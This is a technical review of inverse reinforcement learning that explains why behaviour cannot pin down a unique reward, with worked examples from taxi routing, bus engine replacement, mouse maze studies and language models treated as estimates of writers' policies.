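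$$Q(s,a) = \ln\bar\pi(a\mid s) - g(s) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{b}\mu(b\mid s')\,Q(s',b),$$

and the reward is $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_b\mu(b\mid s)Q(s,b) + g(s)$.

The error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ in well-behaved cases, as long as the demonstrations cover the states and actions to which $\mu$ gives high weight. But the part of the bound that comes from estimating the policy contains a factor of $1/\sqrt{p_{\min}}$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest action probability. This factor is 10 if the rarest action has probability 1%, and 1,000 if it has probability one in a million. The paper suggests keeping estimated probabilities above a small floor, which prevents extreme reward estimates but makes the inferred reward for rare actions depend on the floor chosen.

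DeepPQR, an earlier method, does especially poorly when the demonstrator rarely takes the reference action, because it learns part of its answer only from the times that action is taken. In a simulation with 40 actions, DeepPQR's average squared error rose above 4, while the new method's stayed below 0.5 because its regressions use all the actions.

To see how much the choice of reward matters, suppose an observer has unlimited data from a Home and Away demonstrator with an infinite horizon, a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1. The demonstrator cares only about being at Home. The table shows what the observer would infer under three restrictions and would then predict if the two actions swapped effects.

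| Restriction on the reward | Inferred reward for being at Home | Inferred reward for heading Home | Predicted chance of ending at Home after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest average square | 0.45 | 0.50 | 48% |
| The two actions' rewards average zero in each place | 0 | 0.90 | 29% |
| Being at Home is the only feature | 1 | 0 | 71% |

The correct answer is 71%. All three rewards fit the original behaviour perfectly, and an observer could estimate any of them as precisely as the data allow. The third is right only because the assumed feature happens to be the one the demonstrator cares about.

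Other data can supply the missing information. In another simulation with 20 actions, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* also gave the observer records of the rewards that followed from each state, without the actions, which provided the average reward $g(s)$ directly. With 5,000 of these records, the average squared error fell to 0.21, compared with 0.44 for the same method using a correctly known reference action.

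An observer who only wants to compare policies in the original environment doesn't need to choose a reward, because all compatible rewards give the same comparisons. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore use $\ln\bar\pi$ as the reward and construct confidence intervals whose width shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The observer can estimate the policy and the dynamics with flexible machine-learning methods, as long as every action has at least some minimum probability and the estimates improve fast enough with more data.

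### Looking for the fewest changes

The statistical results above mostly concern rewards that stay the same or depend on known features. Shehab and colleagues let the reward change over time and look for the compatible reward that changes least often. Their method treats the reward formula as linear equations. The observer knows the log-probabilities and solves for the rewards and soft values. If the reward is unrestricted, 1,250 of these unknowns are free in the 25-square grid with five actions and 50 steps. Requiring the reward to stay the same over several steps keeps the equations linear but removes unknowns. A two-step stretch has 250 equations and, once we know the soft values that follow it, only 175 unknowns, so a constant reward is unlikely to fit it by accident.

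The algorithm works backwards from the last step. It finds the longest stretch at the end of the demonstration that one constant reward can explain, marks a change where that stretch begins, and repeats the search from that point. A constant reward that explains a stretch also explains any shorter part of it, so the algorithm can repeatedly halve the range in which the change must lie instead of testing every possible length. With 50 steps, this takes about six tests per change.

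A greedy search of this kind could fail if the reward it chose for a late stretch made an earlier stretch harder to explain. To see that this can't happen, suppose a constant reward explains a stretch, and then add any function $\delta(s)$ to the soft values that follow it. We can add $\delta$ to all the soft values within the stretch as well. This changes the reward by the same potential shaping at every step, so the new reward is still constant. Whether one reward can explain a stretch therefore depends only on the policy during that stretch. (The printed proof adjusts the reward only at the stretch's last step, which would stop it being constant, but adjusting every step repairs it.)

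The algorithm extends the final stretch as far back as possible, so no other explanation of the same policy can have an earlier last change. The same argument applies to each earlier change in turn. With the same number of changes, the algorithm always gets at least as far back as any other explanation, so no explanation can use fewer changes.

The smallest possible number of reward changes can still be lower than the true number. In the two-step Home and Away example, a demonstrator with the act reward is rewarded for heading Home at the first step but not at the last, so its reward changes once. The constant Home reward produces the same policy, so the algorithm would find no change. Choosing the fewest changes favours simple explanations, but we can't confirm from the behaviour that the simplest one is true.

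### Eight million demonstrations

When Shehab and colleagues estimate the policy from demonstrations, they no longer require the equations to hold exactly. They allow each log-probability to lie anywhere within a band around its observed value. If the observed frequency is $\hat p$ after $n$ visits, the band extends on each side by

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\hat p-\epsilon},\qquad \epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2}{1-\delta}},$$

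where $\delta$ is the confidence level, which they set to 0.9999.

They tested the algorithm on the 25-square grid with 50 steps. The reward for each square and action began as a random number between 0 and 1. At five random times they added random amounts to these rewards, up to a limit that rose from 0.1 to 0.4 over the demonstration. They repeated this with ten random rewards and used the adjusted Rand index to measure how well the inferred stretches matched the true ones. The index is 1 for perfect agreement and averages 0 for random guesses.

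| Demonstrations | Agreement with the true stretches | Changes found (true number: 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.393 | 1.1 |
| 400,000 | 0.566 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.726 | 3.5 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.881 | 4.1 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.968 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 1.000 | 5.0 |

The width of the bands explains these numbers. With 200,000 demonstrations, the observer sees each square about 8,000 times at each step on average. For an action with a frequency of 20%, the band extends by 0.14 on each side, so a reward change of 0.1 or less can go undetected. For a frequency of 5%, it extends by 0.99, and for frequencies below about 2.5% the formula gives no usable band. With 8 million demonstrations, the band extends by only 0.02 on each side for a frequency of 20% and 0.09 for a frequency of 5%.

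Wide bands make the algorithm miss changes, but they rarely make it detect changes that didn't happen. Shehab and colleagues report that it never found more changes than there were. An observer who had 200,000 demonstrations and took the result literally would still conclude that this demonstrator's wants changed about once.

Eight million demonstrations of 50 steps contain 400 million choices, far more than any study of people could collect in one setting. The method needs this much data partly because it estimates each square at each step separately, without using data from its neighbours. Larger reward changes would need less data. An observer who assumes a few known features could use far fewer demonstrations, but the result would then depend on having the right features.

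### Unknown features and new grids

Shehab and colleagues also avoid choosing the features in advance. Suppose someone's reward is always a mixture of wanting to be at home and wanting water, in proportions that vary over time. If we make the rewards for each time step a column of a matrix, every column is a combination of the same two features, so the matrix has rank 2. In general, the rank is the smallest number of features that can produce all the rewards. The observer can look for the compatible reward with the lowest rank without knowing the features.

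Minimising the matrix's rank exactly is hard, so they minimise its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. This is a standard substitute that is efficient to compute with, though minimising it doesn't always give the lowest rank.

Shehab and colleagues tested their method on a simulated agent that valued a home square and a water square by amounts that drifted randomly. Many pairs of features can produce the same rewards, so they aligned the recovered pair with the true pair before comparing them. After this alignment, the two pairs matched closely. Without the true features, an observer of a real person would know which set of rewards the features can produce, but not that "home" and "water" were the right pair.

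They then used the inferred rewards to predict behaviour in two new grids, one with barriers and one with "sticky" squares where any action leaves the agent in place 80% of the time. They compared their method with a maximum-entropy method that assumes a constant reward, and with a method for rewards that change, which Ashwood, Jha and Pillow had designed to study mice. They gave the constant-reward method the true features. The table gives the log-likelihood of behaviour that is optimal for the true reward, where higher is better.

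| Source of the prediction | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.2495 | −1.2223 |
| Low-rank reward of Shehab and colleagues | −1.2516 | −1.2438 |
| Policy from the original grid, unchanged | −1.2851 | −1.3021 |
| Method designed for the mouse study | −1.3546 | −1.2778 |
| Constant-reward method | −1.3236 | −1.3279 |

The third row is a useful baseline because it requires no inferred reward. The low-rank method closed 94% of the gap between the old policy and the true reward in the grid with barriers, and 73% in the sticky grid. In the grid with barriers, both other methods predicted worse than the old policy.

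The comparison with the mouse method is uneven. That method received far fewer demonstrations because it couldn't handle as many, though Shehab and colleagues gave it five times the number its designers had reported using. The low-rank method worked from the exact policy, and the test also suited it because the true reward was a mixture of two features.

In all these experiments, the simulated agent follows the maximum-entropy model exactly and the observer knows its temperature, its discount factor and the environment dynamics. The experiments therefore show that the algorithms can recover a reward when the model is true and data are plentiful, but not whether a person whose behaviour changes over time has a changing reward. Every demonstration must also follow the same timetable. If some people get thirsty at step 10 and others at step 30, the pooled frequencies may describe a policy that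 none of them follows.

Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, do not assume a common timetable. They assume a small number of goals, each with its own reward, and train a neural network to estimate which goal is active from what has happened so far in that demonstration. Their model predicted new demonstrations better than the alternatives in every setting they tried. They take this as a sign that people, animals and programs switch between separate goals. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because replacing each goal's reward with a different one could produce the same behaviour.

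### Demonstrators with known biases

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan deliberately simulate demonstrators that violate the usual model. They argue that simulation is necessary because nobody knows a real person's true reward, and any attempt to infer it relies on the same assumptions about human error that the experiment is meant to test. To simulate these demonstrators, they start from the calculation a perfect optimiser uses to value its actions and change one part at a time.

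| Bias | What the demonstrator does differently |
|---|---|
| Noise | Usually takes better actions, but sometimes takes worse ones |
| Illusion of control | Treats the likeliest outcome as more certain than it is |
| Optimism or pessimism | Overestimates the chance of good outcomes, or of bad ones |
| Loss aversion | Underweights large gains and losses, and can weigh losses more heavily than gains |
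| Focus on extremes | Cares about the best single moment instead of the total |
| Short-sightedness | Discounts the future too steeply, or ignores everything beyond a few steps |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts heavily over short delays but less over long ones |

Each bias has an adjustable strength. The first tests used 20 random environments with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. The observer knew the bias exactly and updated its beliefs with Bayes' rule. The score was the negative logarithm of the probability the observer gave to the true reward. Lower scores are better, and a uniform guess over the 64 rewards scores 4.16.

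With 30-step demonstrations, every bias except loss aversion had some strength at which the observer learned more than it did from a perfect optimiser. Strong optimism helped most. The reverse of the illusion of control, in which the demonstrator treats all possible outcomes as almost equally likely, helped second most. These comparisons use the best strength for each bias, and many other strengths made the inference worse.

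The paper's grid example shows how a mistake can be informative. A large reward lies on the far side of a hole in the ice, and a small one lies nearby. A perfect optimiser always goes around the hole to the large reward, whether the small one is worth 1 or nothing. A demonstrator that looks only five steps ahead goes to the small reward if it is worth anything, so an observer who knows about the short-sightedness can tell whether the small reward has any value.

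The same route misleads an observer who thinks the demonstrator is merely noisy. Such an observer concludes that the far reward can't be much larger than the near one, when in fact the demonstrator never considered it. In some of the simulations, treating a biased demonstrator as noisy did so much harm that the observer would have done better to ignore the demonstrations and keep its initial beliefs. (The noisy model here is close to the maximum-entropy model. It allows for the reward lost to later randomness but has no entropy bonus.)

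In a simulation of a car merging between two others, an observer had to infer which of four strengths of preference for speed the driver had. Lower scores are better, and an even guess scores 1.386. An observer who knew how far ahead the driver planned scored 0.690 when the driver planned three steps ahead, 0.824 for five steps and 1.383 for seven. The driver that planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever its preference, so the observer learned almost nothing. The short-sighted drivers with the strongest preference for speed left the road to overtake.

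An observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength usually did better than one that assumed noise. The same was true of an observer that confused steep discounting with a fixed planning limit, both forms of short-sightedness. These results give some support to modelling human biases roughly, provided that the observer identifies the main one among the several that a real person probably has.

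Chan, Critch and Dragan also prove that noisy choices can reveal a reward completely in cases where perfect choices reveal nothing. Their proof uses a single choice between two actions, like the earlier choice between two routes, and assumes that the observer knows the probabilities exactly. At a temperature of 1, the demonstrator takes an action that is worse by 10 about 4.5 times in 100,000 choices, and one that is worse by 11 about 1.7 times. Few observers could collect enough data to detect this difference.

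### Learning the bias from labelled examples

Making a standard model more flexible may not compensate for leaving out a bias. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, the observer fitted such a model to 100 trips by the simulated driver who overlooks ice. Besides the extra reward for ice, the model had free parameters for the driver's noise, rate of purely random actions and discount factor. Even with these parameters, it was not guaranteed to reproduce the driver's behaviour, let alone recover the driver's reward.

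In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) infer rewards without modelling the demonstrator. They train a neural network to predict the reward from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the reward behind each one. The demonstrations can be arbitrarily poor, or even gestures, as long as new demonstrators behave in the same way as those in the examples. The method scored close to the maximum on an existing test with biased simulated demonstrators and also worked on simulated robot-arm tasks.

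Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, the predictions become as accurate as the behaviour allows. If two rewards lead to the same behaviour, the network trained with squared error predicts their average, weighted by how common each was in the examples. For a Home and Away demonstrator, it would predict a mixture of liking Home and liking to move towards it, in proportions set by whoever assembled the data.

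The method also needs examples with known rewards. An experimenter can create these by giving people a task and paying them for doing it well, if they care about the payment and little else. To create examples that reflect the wants people already have, the experimenter would first have to find out what those wants are, which is the original problem.

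## Data from people and animals

Researchers can't observe the true reward of a person or animal, so they usually judge a fitted model by how well it predicts behaviour they left out of the fitting. By that standard, the maximum-entropy model and its extensions have done well with taxi drivers and mice. But all rewards compatible with the demonstrators' policy lead to the same predictions in the same environment, so these results are better evidence about the demonstrators' behaviour than about their rewards.

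### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested their 2008 method on 25 taxi drivers, whose cars they tracked by GPS for twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They split the records into about 13,000 trips on a network of more than 300,000 road segments and discarded the roughly 30% of trips that were too short, circular or noisy. They fitted the model to a fifth of the remaining trips and tested it on the other 7,403.

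The reward was a weighted sum of 22 features. These counted the miles driven on each type of road, at each speed level and on roads with each number of lanes, plus the number of turns of each kind. The weights were the same for all drivers and destinations. For each test trip, the model predicted the route from its start and end points.

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips with at least 90% of distance shared | Average log-probability of the real route |
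|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Boltzmann-rational, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Boltzmann-rational, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum-entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

(The maximum-margin method looks for costs that make the driver's route better than every alternative by a clear margin.)

The maximum-entropy model did best on every measure, by small but statistically significant margins. A model that uses only speeds predicts 72% of the distance correctly, and the 22 features add about six percentage points. The maximum-entropy model predicted nearly 80% of the distance correctly, which Rawat and Rust misreport as nearly 80% of paths. It came close to predicting the whole route on 53% of trips.

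The gap in log-probability looks larger, since the maximum-entropy model gave the real route about 2.9 times as much probability on average. Part of this gap may arise because Ziebart and colleagues limited their model to reasonably good routes to save computing time, which leaves more probability for each of those routes.

Many of the test trips presumably had destinations that were not in the training data, but even a new destination can't distinguish between compatible rewards. Suppose the drivers also enjoyed each block that took them closer to downtown and equally disliked each block that took them away from it. This would be potential shaping, so it wouldn't change their routes to any destination. The 22 features exclude such a preference by assumption, which does no harm when predicting routes but would matter when predicting where an off-duty driver would go.

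Assuming that the same weights apply at all hours is also a strong assumption. *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion paper by the same group, used data from the same drivers to fit preferences that depend on the context of the trip. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, which fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the quality of its recommended routes rose by 16–24%.

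### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied a single demonstrator, Harold Zurcher, who supervised maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, he could keep the engine in each bus or replace it with a rebuilt one. The records covered about ten years and 162 buses. Rust fitted the model to the 104 newest buses, on which Zurcher had replaced 60 engines.

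The state was the mileage since the last replacement. Keeping an engine had an operating cost that rose with mileage and included the goodwill the company lost when a bus broke down. Replacing the engine cost about $9,500 on the newer models and $7,500 on the buses from 1975. Across the fleet, engines lasted 216,000 miles on average, but some lasted about 80,000 and others more than 380,000. A superintendent who considered only mileage would have replaced them all at about the same mileage, so in the model, the spread comes from shocks that Zurcher saw and Rust didn't.

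Zurcher replaced engines on the newer buses 57,600 miles earlier than on the 1975 ones, although the newer buses' engines cost about 25% more. From this, Rust presumed that operating costs rose faster on the newer buses. That may be right, but Zurcher may only have expected costs to rise faster, or may have cared more about breakdowns on those buses. Rust had no records of breakdowns or of routine maintenance costs. The model uses only the expected cost of a breakdown, which is its probability times the damage it does. A superintendent who thought breakdowns twice as likely but half as damaging would have made the same decisions.

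Rust also tested whether Zurcher looked ahead. Someone who ignored the future would rarely spend $8,000 on an engine unless it saved about that much in the coming month, so operating costs would have to climb very steeply to explain the replacements. Rust found that a monthly discount factor of 0.9999 fitted better than zero, with a p-value of 0.053 in the preferred model. In *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, Ferrall (2023) corrected discrepancies in the data processing and repeated all six of Rust's tests, and the p-values hardly changed.

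This is fairly weak evidence for something most people would assume about an experienced manager. The evidence also depends on the assumed shape of the cost curve. If the monthly reward could take any form, a model of a superintendent who ignored the future would fit the records perfectly, because using the logarithms of the action probabilities as the reward would reproduce those probabilities.

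The model also left out the company's practice of moving older buses to quieter routes, which is another way to put off replacing an engine. Rust knew this and kept the simpler model, partly because data from 104 buses would not have been enough to separate the two decisions.

Rust used the fitted model to predict how many engines the company would replace at different prices. This is one of the safer uses of such a model, because a price change alters a payment by a known amount. Once the replacement costs have fixed the value of a dollar, every compatible reward leads to the same prediction. Predicting what Zurcher would do if engines wore out more slowly is harder, because the prediction depends on which compatible reward is the true one.

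### Mice with changing goals

Matthew Rosenberg and colleagues let two groups of ten mice roam a dark maze of 127 nodes for seven hours. One group was short of water and could drink at a port at one of the dead ends, while the other was not short of water and had no port. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) used these data to infer rewards that change during a trip through the maze.

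They assumed that the reward at time $t$ is a mixture of a few *goal maps*,

$$r_t(s) = \sum_k \alpha_{k,t}\,u_k(s),$$

where the map $u_k$ gives a value to each node and the weight $\alpha_{k,t}$ drifts gradually over time. For a trip of 20 one-second steps with two maps, this takes 294 numbers. A separate value for every node at every step would take 2,540.

The trips varied widely, so Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to select similar ones, leaving 200 trips by the thirsty mice and 207 by the others. They fitted the model to 80% of each set. For the thirsty mice, the fit produced a "water" map and a "home" map, with water more rewarding at first and home more rewarding after about six seconds. For the other mice, it produced a "home" map and an "explore" map that assigned value to much of the maze. In both groups, the model predicted the remaining trips far better than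 two maximum-entropy methods with a fixed reward.

Comparing the groups is a useful check. The method gave no special value to the port's location for mice that had no port there. But a count of visits would have shown the same thing, and the groups differed both in thirst and in whether there was anything to drink.

Ashwood and colleagues explain the switch from water to home by satiation and fatigue. But the port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk had a good reason to leave even if it was still thirsty. The fixed-reward methods couldn't represent this because their state recorded only the mouse's location, not whether it had just drunk. Their poor predictions therefore don't show that the mouse's wants changed.

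The model also differs from the time-varying one derived earlier. It computes

$$Q^t(s,a) = r_t(s) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\ln\sum_{a'}e^{Q^t(s',a')},$$

with the same $t$ on both sides. At every moment, the mouse plans as if its present reward will last forever. A mouse that sets out for the port already intending to go home afterwards doesn't fit this description, and the method would record its plan as a change in what it wants.

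Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, analysed the thirsty mice again without selecting similar trips. They used 238 stretches of 500 steps, or about 119,000 choices, compared with about 4,000 in the earlier analysis. In their model, the mouse switches between a few hidden modes, each with its own reward, and the chance of switching depends on its location. The reward can also depend on the previous node.

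A model with three modes fitted best, and Ke and colleagues named the modes water, home and explore. In the explore mode, a mouse already at the port got a reward of 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, as we would expect if the port had just run dry. This model predicted the 20% of stretches they had left out better than a model with a single reward or versions without the dependence on history. The predictions improved further when the history covered three or four nodes.

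The thirsty mice therefore have an "explore" goal in one analysis but not in the other, possibly because the analysts kept different trips. The two models also explain the behaviour differently. A reward that depends on the previous node is equivalent to a fixed reward on a larger state that includes that node. Recording more in the state reduces how much the reward has to change over time, so some of what Ashwood and colleagues describe as a changing reward becomes memory in the later model.

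### Comparing inferred rewards with dopamine

Behaviour alone can't show which of the rewards compatible with it is the true one, but a measurement from inside the animal could in principle. Ke and colleagues tried this with recordings of mice wandering around an empty arena while sensors measured dopamine in part of the brain. They described the behaviour as a series of "syllables", such as walking, sniffing and grooming. The state was the current syllable and the action was the next one. They used 159 recordings of 300 syllables each and inferred five modes.

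Across the five modes, the correlations between the inferred reward and average dopamine were 0.48, 0.40, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.04. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied a different method to the same experiment and found a correlation of about 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variation, and one of 0.48 for 23%.

Even a much higher correlation might not help. On a widely held view, dopamine signals how much better things are going than the animal expected, not reward itself. In the maximum-entropy model, the closest equivalent is the reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state, minus the soft value of the present one. When actions have certain outcomes, as they do here, the formula for a compatible reward gives

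$$r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') - V(s) = \lambda\ln\pi(a\mid s).$$

The right-hand side contains only the policy, so the signal is the same for every reward compatible with that policy. If dopamine works this way, measuring it can provide evidence for the model but can't show which of those rewards is the right one.

In the arena data, the maximum-entropy method with a single reward scored −2.206 on the recordings that Ke and colleagues had held out. This score seems to be the average natural logarithm of the probability per choice, in which case guessing evenly among the nine syllables would have scored slightly better, at −2.197. A single reward that depends on both state and action can reproduce any fixed table of transition probabilities between syllables. The single-reward method was therefore probably restricted or badly fitted, and outperforming it is weak evidence that the mice had several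 goals.

### Jumps and fraudulent payments

Researchers have also fitted changing objectives to people's movements. In *Inverse Optimal Control with Time-Varying Objectives*, Westermann, Lin and Kulić (2020) let the weights on several movement costs change during a jump. Their method comes from control engineering and does not use an entropy bonus. As in the mouse studies, behavior could change without any change in what the subject is trying to do, because the body behaves differently on the ground and in the air, and because a jumper near the landing has little of the movement left to plan.

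He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the maximum-entropy approach to payment fraud at Ant International, a payment company. The state is the whole history of payments and their outcomes, and an action is the next payment, with its card, device, amount and delay. The reward is a weighted sum of features, some of which combine the last outcome with the next action. One such feature records whether the fraudster switches cards but keeps the same device after the system rejects a payment as risky.

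He and colleagues use the fitted policy to generate artificial fraud, which they add to the training data of a fraud detector. They report that this worked better than other ways of generating examples, and that tests in the live payment system confirmed the benefit. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the reward is what fraudsters want, as long as the artificial payments resemble real ones. They also use the weights to point investigators to suspicious parts of a sequence. This is reasonable if the investigators read the weights as a summary of behaviour.

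### Do people make independent mistakes?

The maximum-entropy model treats each choice as an independent random draw. Suppose commuters take the slower of two routes on 10% of days. Each may take it one day in ten, or a tenth of them may take it every day. Both patterns give the same average but different forecasts for any one person. After watching someone take the slow route five days running, an observer who uses the maximum-entropy model with a known reward still gives it a 10% chance on the sixth. If people tend to repeat their mistakes, that person is almost certain to take it again.

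Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, model the second kind of person. They assume that someone draws a whole policy, with a probability that grows exponentially with its expected reward, and then keeps to it. An observer can infer the policy while watching. On recordings of people playing Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, this model predicted people's actions better than the standard one, and about as well as models trained to imitate people from far more human data. This counts against independent randomness as a description of individuals, though such randomness may still describe the average of many people.

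Simulated demonstrators can also be a poor guide to how well an algorithm will learn from people. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini and colleagues (2021) trained hundreds of thousands of imitation programs on demonstrations by people and by other programs. The best design choices for one kind of demonstration weren't always best for the other. Skalse and Abate cite this as evidence that human data differ from data generated under the standard assumptions, but the study doesn't show which assumption fails or how much the failure would distort an inferred reward.

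### Mistaken beliefs look like different wants

All these studies assume that the demonstrator knows how the environment works. Economists call this *rational expectations*. Suppose instead that the demonstrator plans with believed probabilities $\tilde P$ while the true ones are $P$. If an observer assumes that the beliefs are correct and fills in the demonstrator's own soft values $V$, the inferred reward is

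$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\big(\tilde P(s'\mid s,a) - P(s'\mid s,a)\big)V(s').$$

The mistake appears as an extra reward for any action whose consequences the demonstrator overrates.

A lottery player values winning at 10 and losing at −1, and believes the chance of winning is 2% when it is really 1%. To this player the ticket seems to be worth −0.78, so the player buys it 31% of the time at a temperature of 1. An observer who assumes that the player knows the odds, and that losing is worth −1, infers a value of 21 for winning. The two explanations fit the player's choices equally well until someone tells the player the true odds. A player who had the odds wrong and believes the correction then buys the ticket 29% of the time, while a player who really values winning at 21 and already knew the odds still buys it 31% of the time.

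Behaviour can't determine both a person's beliefs and their rewards. In a 25-square grid with five actions and an infinite horizon, a stationary policy supplies 100 independent numbers, while the person's beliefs about transitions alone contain 3,000. Rawat and Rust point out that methods which learn directly from recorded transitions, without estimating the dynamics, have the same problem. These methods use what actually happened in place of what the person expected.

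One solution is to study people whose reward is fairly certain. Rawat and Rust describe work by Axel Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis players, who choose where to aim each serve. If a server's reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, these choices reveal the server's beliefs about the chance of winning with each serve. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the players serve suboptimally because their beliefs are distorted. This conclusion depends on the assumed reward, because a player who also wanted to save energy or avoid an embarrassing double fault would seem to have misjudged the odds.

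A laboratory gives more control, because the experimenter can set the true probabilities and pay people for doing well. Rawat and Rust cite experiments in which people chose badly because their beliefs departed from Bayes' rule, the correct way to update probabilities on new evidence. Researchers can also ask people how likely they think each outcome is, but people may not act on the probabilities they report.

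None of this works on mice. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the thirsty mice learned the best path to the water within the first hour, and Ashwood and colleagues left out roughly the first 25 trips of each animal. It is therefore plausible that the mice had accurate beliefs about the path to the water, but less plausible that they had accurate beliefs about the rest of the maze. Ke and colleagues suggest that incomplete knowledge may be why longer histories improved their predictions.

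### What a successful prediction can establish

Held-out behaviour from the same environment can't distinguish between compatible rewards because, as van der Laan and colleagues note, they all give the data the same likelihood. Predicting behaviour after something has changed is a stronger test, but how much stronger depends on the change.

| What changes | Do all compatible rewards make the same prediction? |
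|---|---|
| Nothing, and the observer predicts held-out behaviour | Yes |
| The destination of a trip | Yes |
| Someone adds a known payment for an action | Yes |
| An option disappears | Yes |
| An action leads somewhere new | No |
| The demonstrator becomes more or less patient | No |

Removing an option is like adding a payment in this respect, because the remaining actions still lead to the same places as before. (This assumes that the observer knows the policy in every state. With a restricted set of features, these tests can still reveal wrong weights.)

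The best-known success in economics is Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin's study of a field experiment in Mexico that paid some families to keep their children in school. They fitted their model to families who received no payments and predicted how the others would respond. Rawat and Rust describe the predictions as accurate. The model could easily have failed this test, for example if its estimates of how strongly money affects the decision or how far ahead parents look had been wrong. But a model with a reward for being educated and a model with a reward for attending school could both have passed.

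Rawat and Rust report a similar success by Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang (2026), who studied readers of fiction published in instalments. The state includes the text of the chapters, and the model assumes that a reader who gives up a story gets a reward of zero from then on. Fitted to a control group, the model accurately predicted how a treatment group's behaviour would change. If the treatment only altered prices, this test has the same limit as the Mexican test. Assuming a reward of zero is at least more believable for stopping than for most actions, since someone who has left a story gets nothing more from it.

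The driving study by Zhuang and colleagues (2024), which Rawat and Rust cite, comes closer to changing the environment. Rewards inferred from human drivers helped an automated car in traffic situations that were not in its training. This is evidence that the rewards are useful for driving, but a car can drive well in a new situation without doing what those drivers would have done.

None of the taxi, bus and mouse studies includes data on the same demonstrators after their actions began to have different results. The maze would be a good place to collect such data. An experimenter could move the walls so that the turns that used to lead to the water led away from it, and then see whether the mice headed for the water or kept making the same turns. The experimenter would have to give the mice time to learn the new layout and drop old habits before drawing conclusions from their choices.

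## Human-written text as demonstrations

Writing is also a sequence of choices, and far more records of it exist than of taxi trips or mice in mazes. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next *token* (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). The environment dynamics are deterministic, because choosing a token adds it to the end of the text.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Developers first train it to predict a huge collection of mostly human text. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch et al., 2024) describes this as imitation learning, with the writers as demonstrators. The trained model is therefore an estimate of the writers' policy. It can't rely on counting which tokens followed each repeat of the same text, so it generalises from similar passages.

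### The total reward of a text

Language models normally give every token a probability above zero, so by the general theorem each is optimal for infinitely many rewards. Without discounting, the rewards compatible with a policy $\pi$ are

$$r(s_t,a_t) = \lambda\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t) + v(s_t) - v(s_{t+1}).$$

The formula needs no average over next states, because each token leads to only one. Now add up the rewards for a text $y$ that follows a prompt $x$, with $v = 0$ once the text is finished. All the soft values cancel except the first, which leaves

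$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = \lambda\ln\pi(y\mid x) + v(x).$$

The total reward of a finished text equals the temperature times its log-probability, plus a constant for the prompt. An observer can therefore work out how much better one answer is than another to the same prompt. The constant can differ between prompts, so the observer can't tell which prompt the writer would rather answer.

Suppose a restaurant reviewer has written "The soup was" and continues with three tokens: "not", "bad" and a full stop that ends the text. The table gives three compatible rewards at a temperature of 1, with the prompt's constant set to zero.

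| Token | Probability | Reward equal to the log-probability | All reward at the end | Soft value of 2 after "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.40 | −0.92 | 0 | −2.92 |
| bad | 0.75 | −0.29 | 0 | 1.71 |
| full stop | 0.50 | −0.69 | −1.90 | −0.69 |
| Whole text | 0.15 | −1.90 | −1.90 | −1.90 |

In the last column, the reviewer dislikes writing "not" but likes writing "bad" after it. In the column before, the reviewer cares only about the finished sentence. If "not good." has a probability of 0.05, "not bad." scores $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ higher than "not good." under all three rewards. We can't tell from the policy how much of that total belongs to each word.

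Looking inside the model does not settle this. A language model computes a score for each token, called a *logit*, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax rule. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) prove in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that if we read the logits as $Q$, each set of logits corresponds to exactly one set of token rewards. But training to predict text depends only on the probabilities, which don't change if we add the same number to every logit in a state. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q* that this free number plays the role of the potential in potential shaping.

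### Rewards relative to a reference model

Developers usually go on to train the model for a particular purpose, with a penalty for moving too far from a *reference model*, often the model they started with. The penalty replaces the entropy bonus with $-\lambda D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ at each token. This is the same as keeping the entropy bonus and adding $\lambda\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)$ to the reward. If we subtract that term from the formula above, the total becomes

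$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = \lambda\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + v(x).$$

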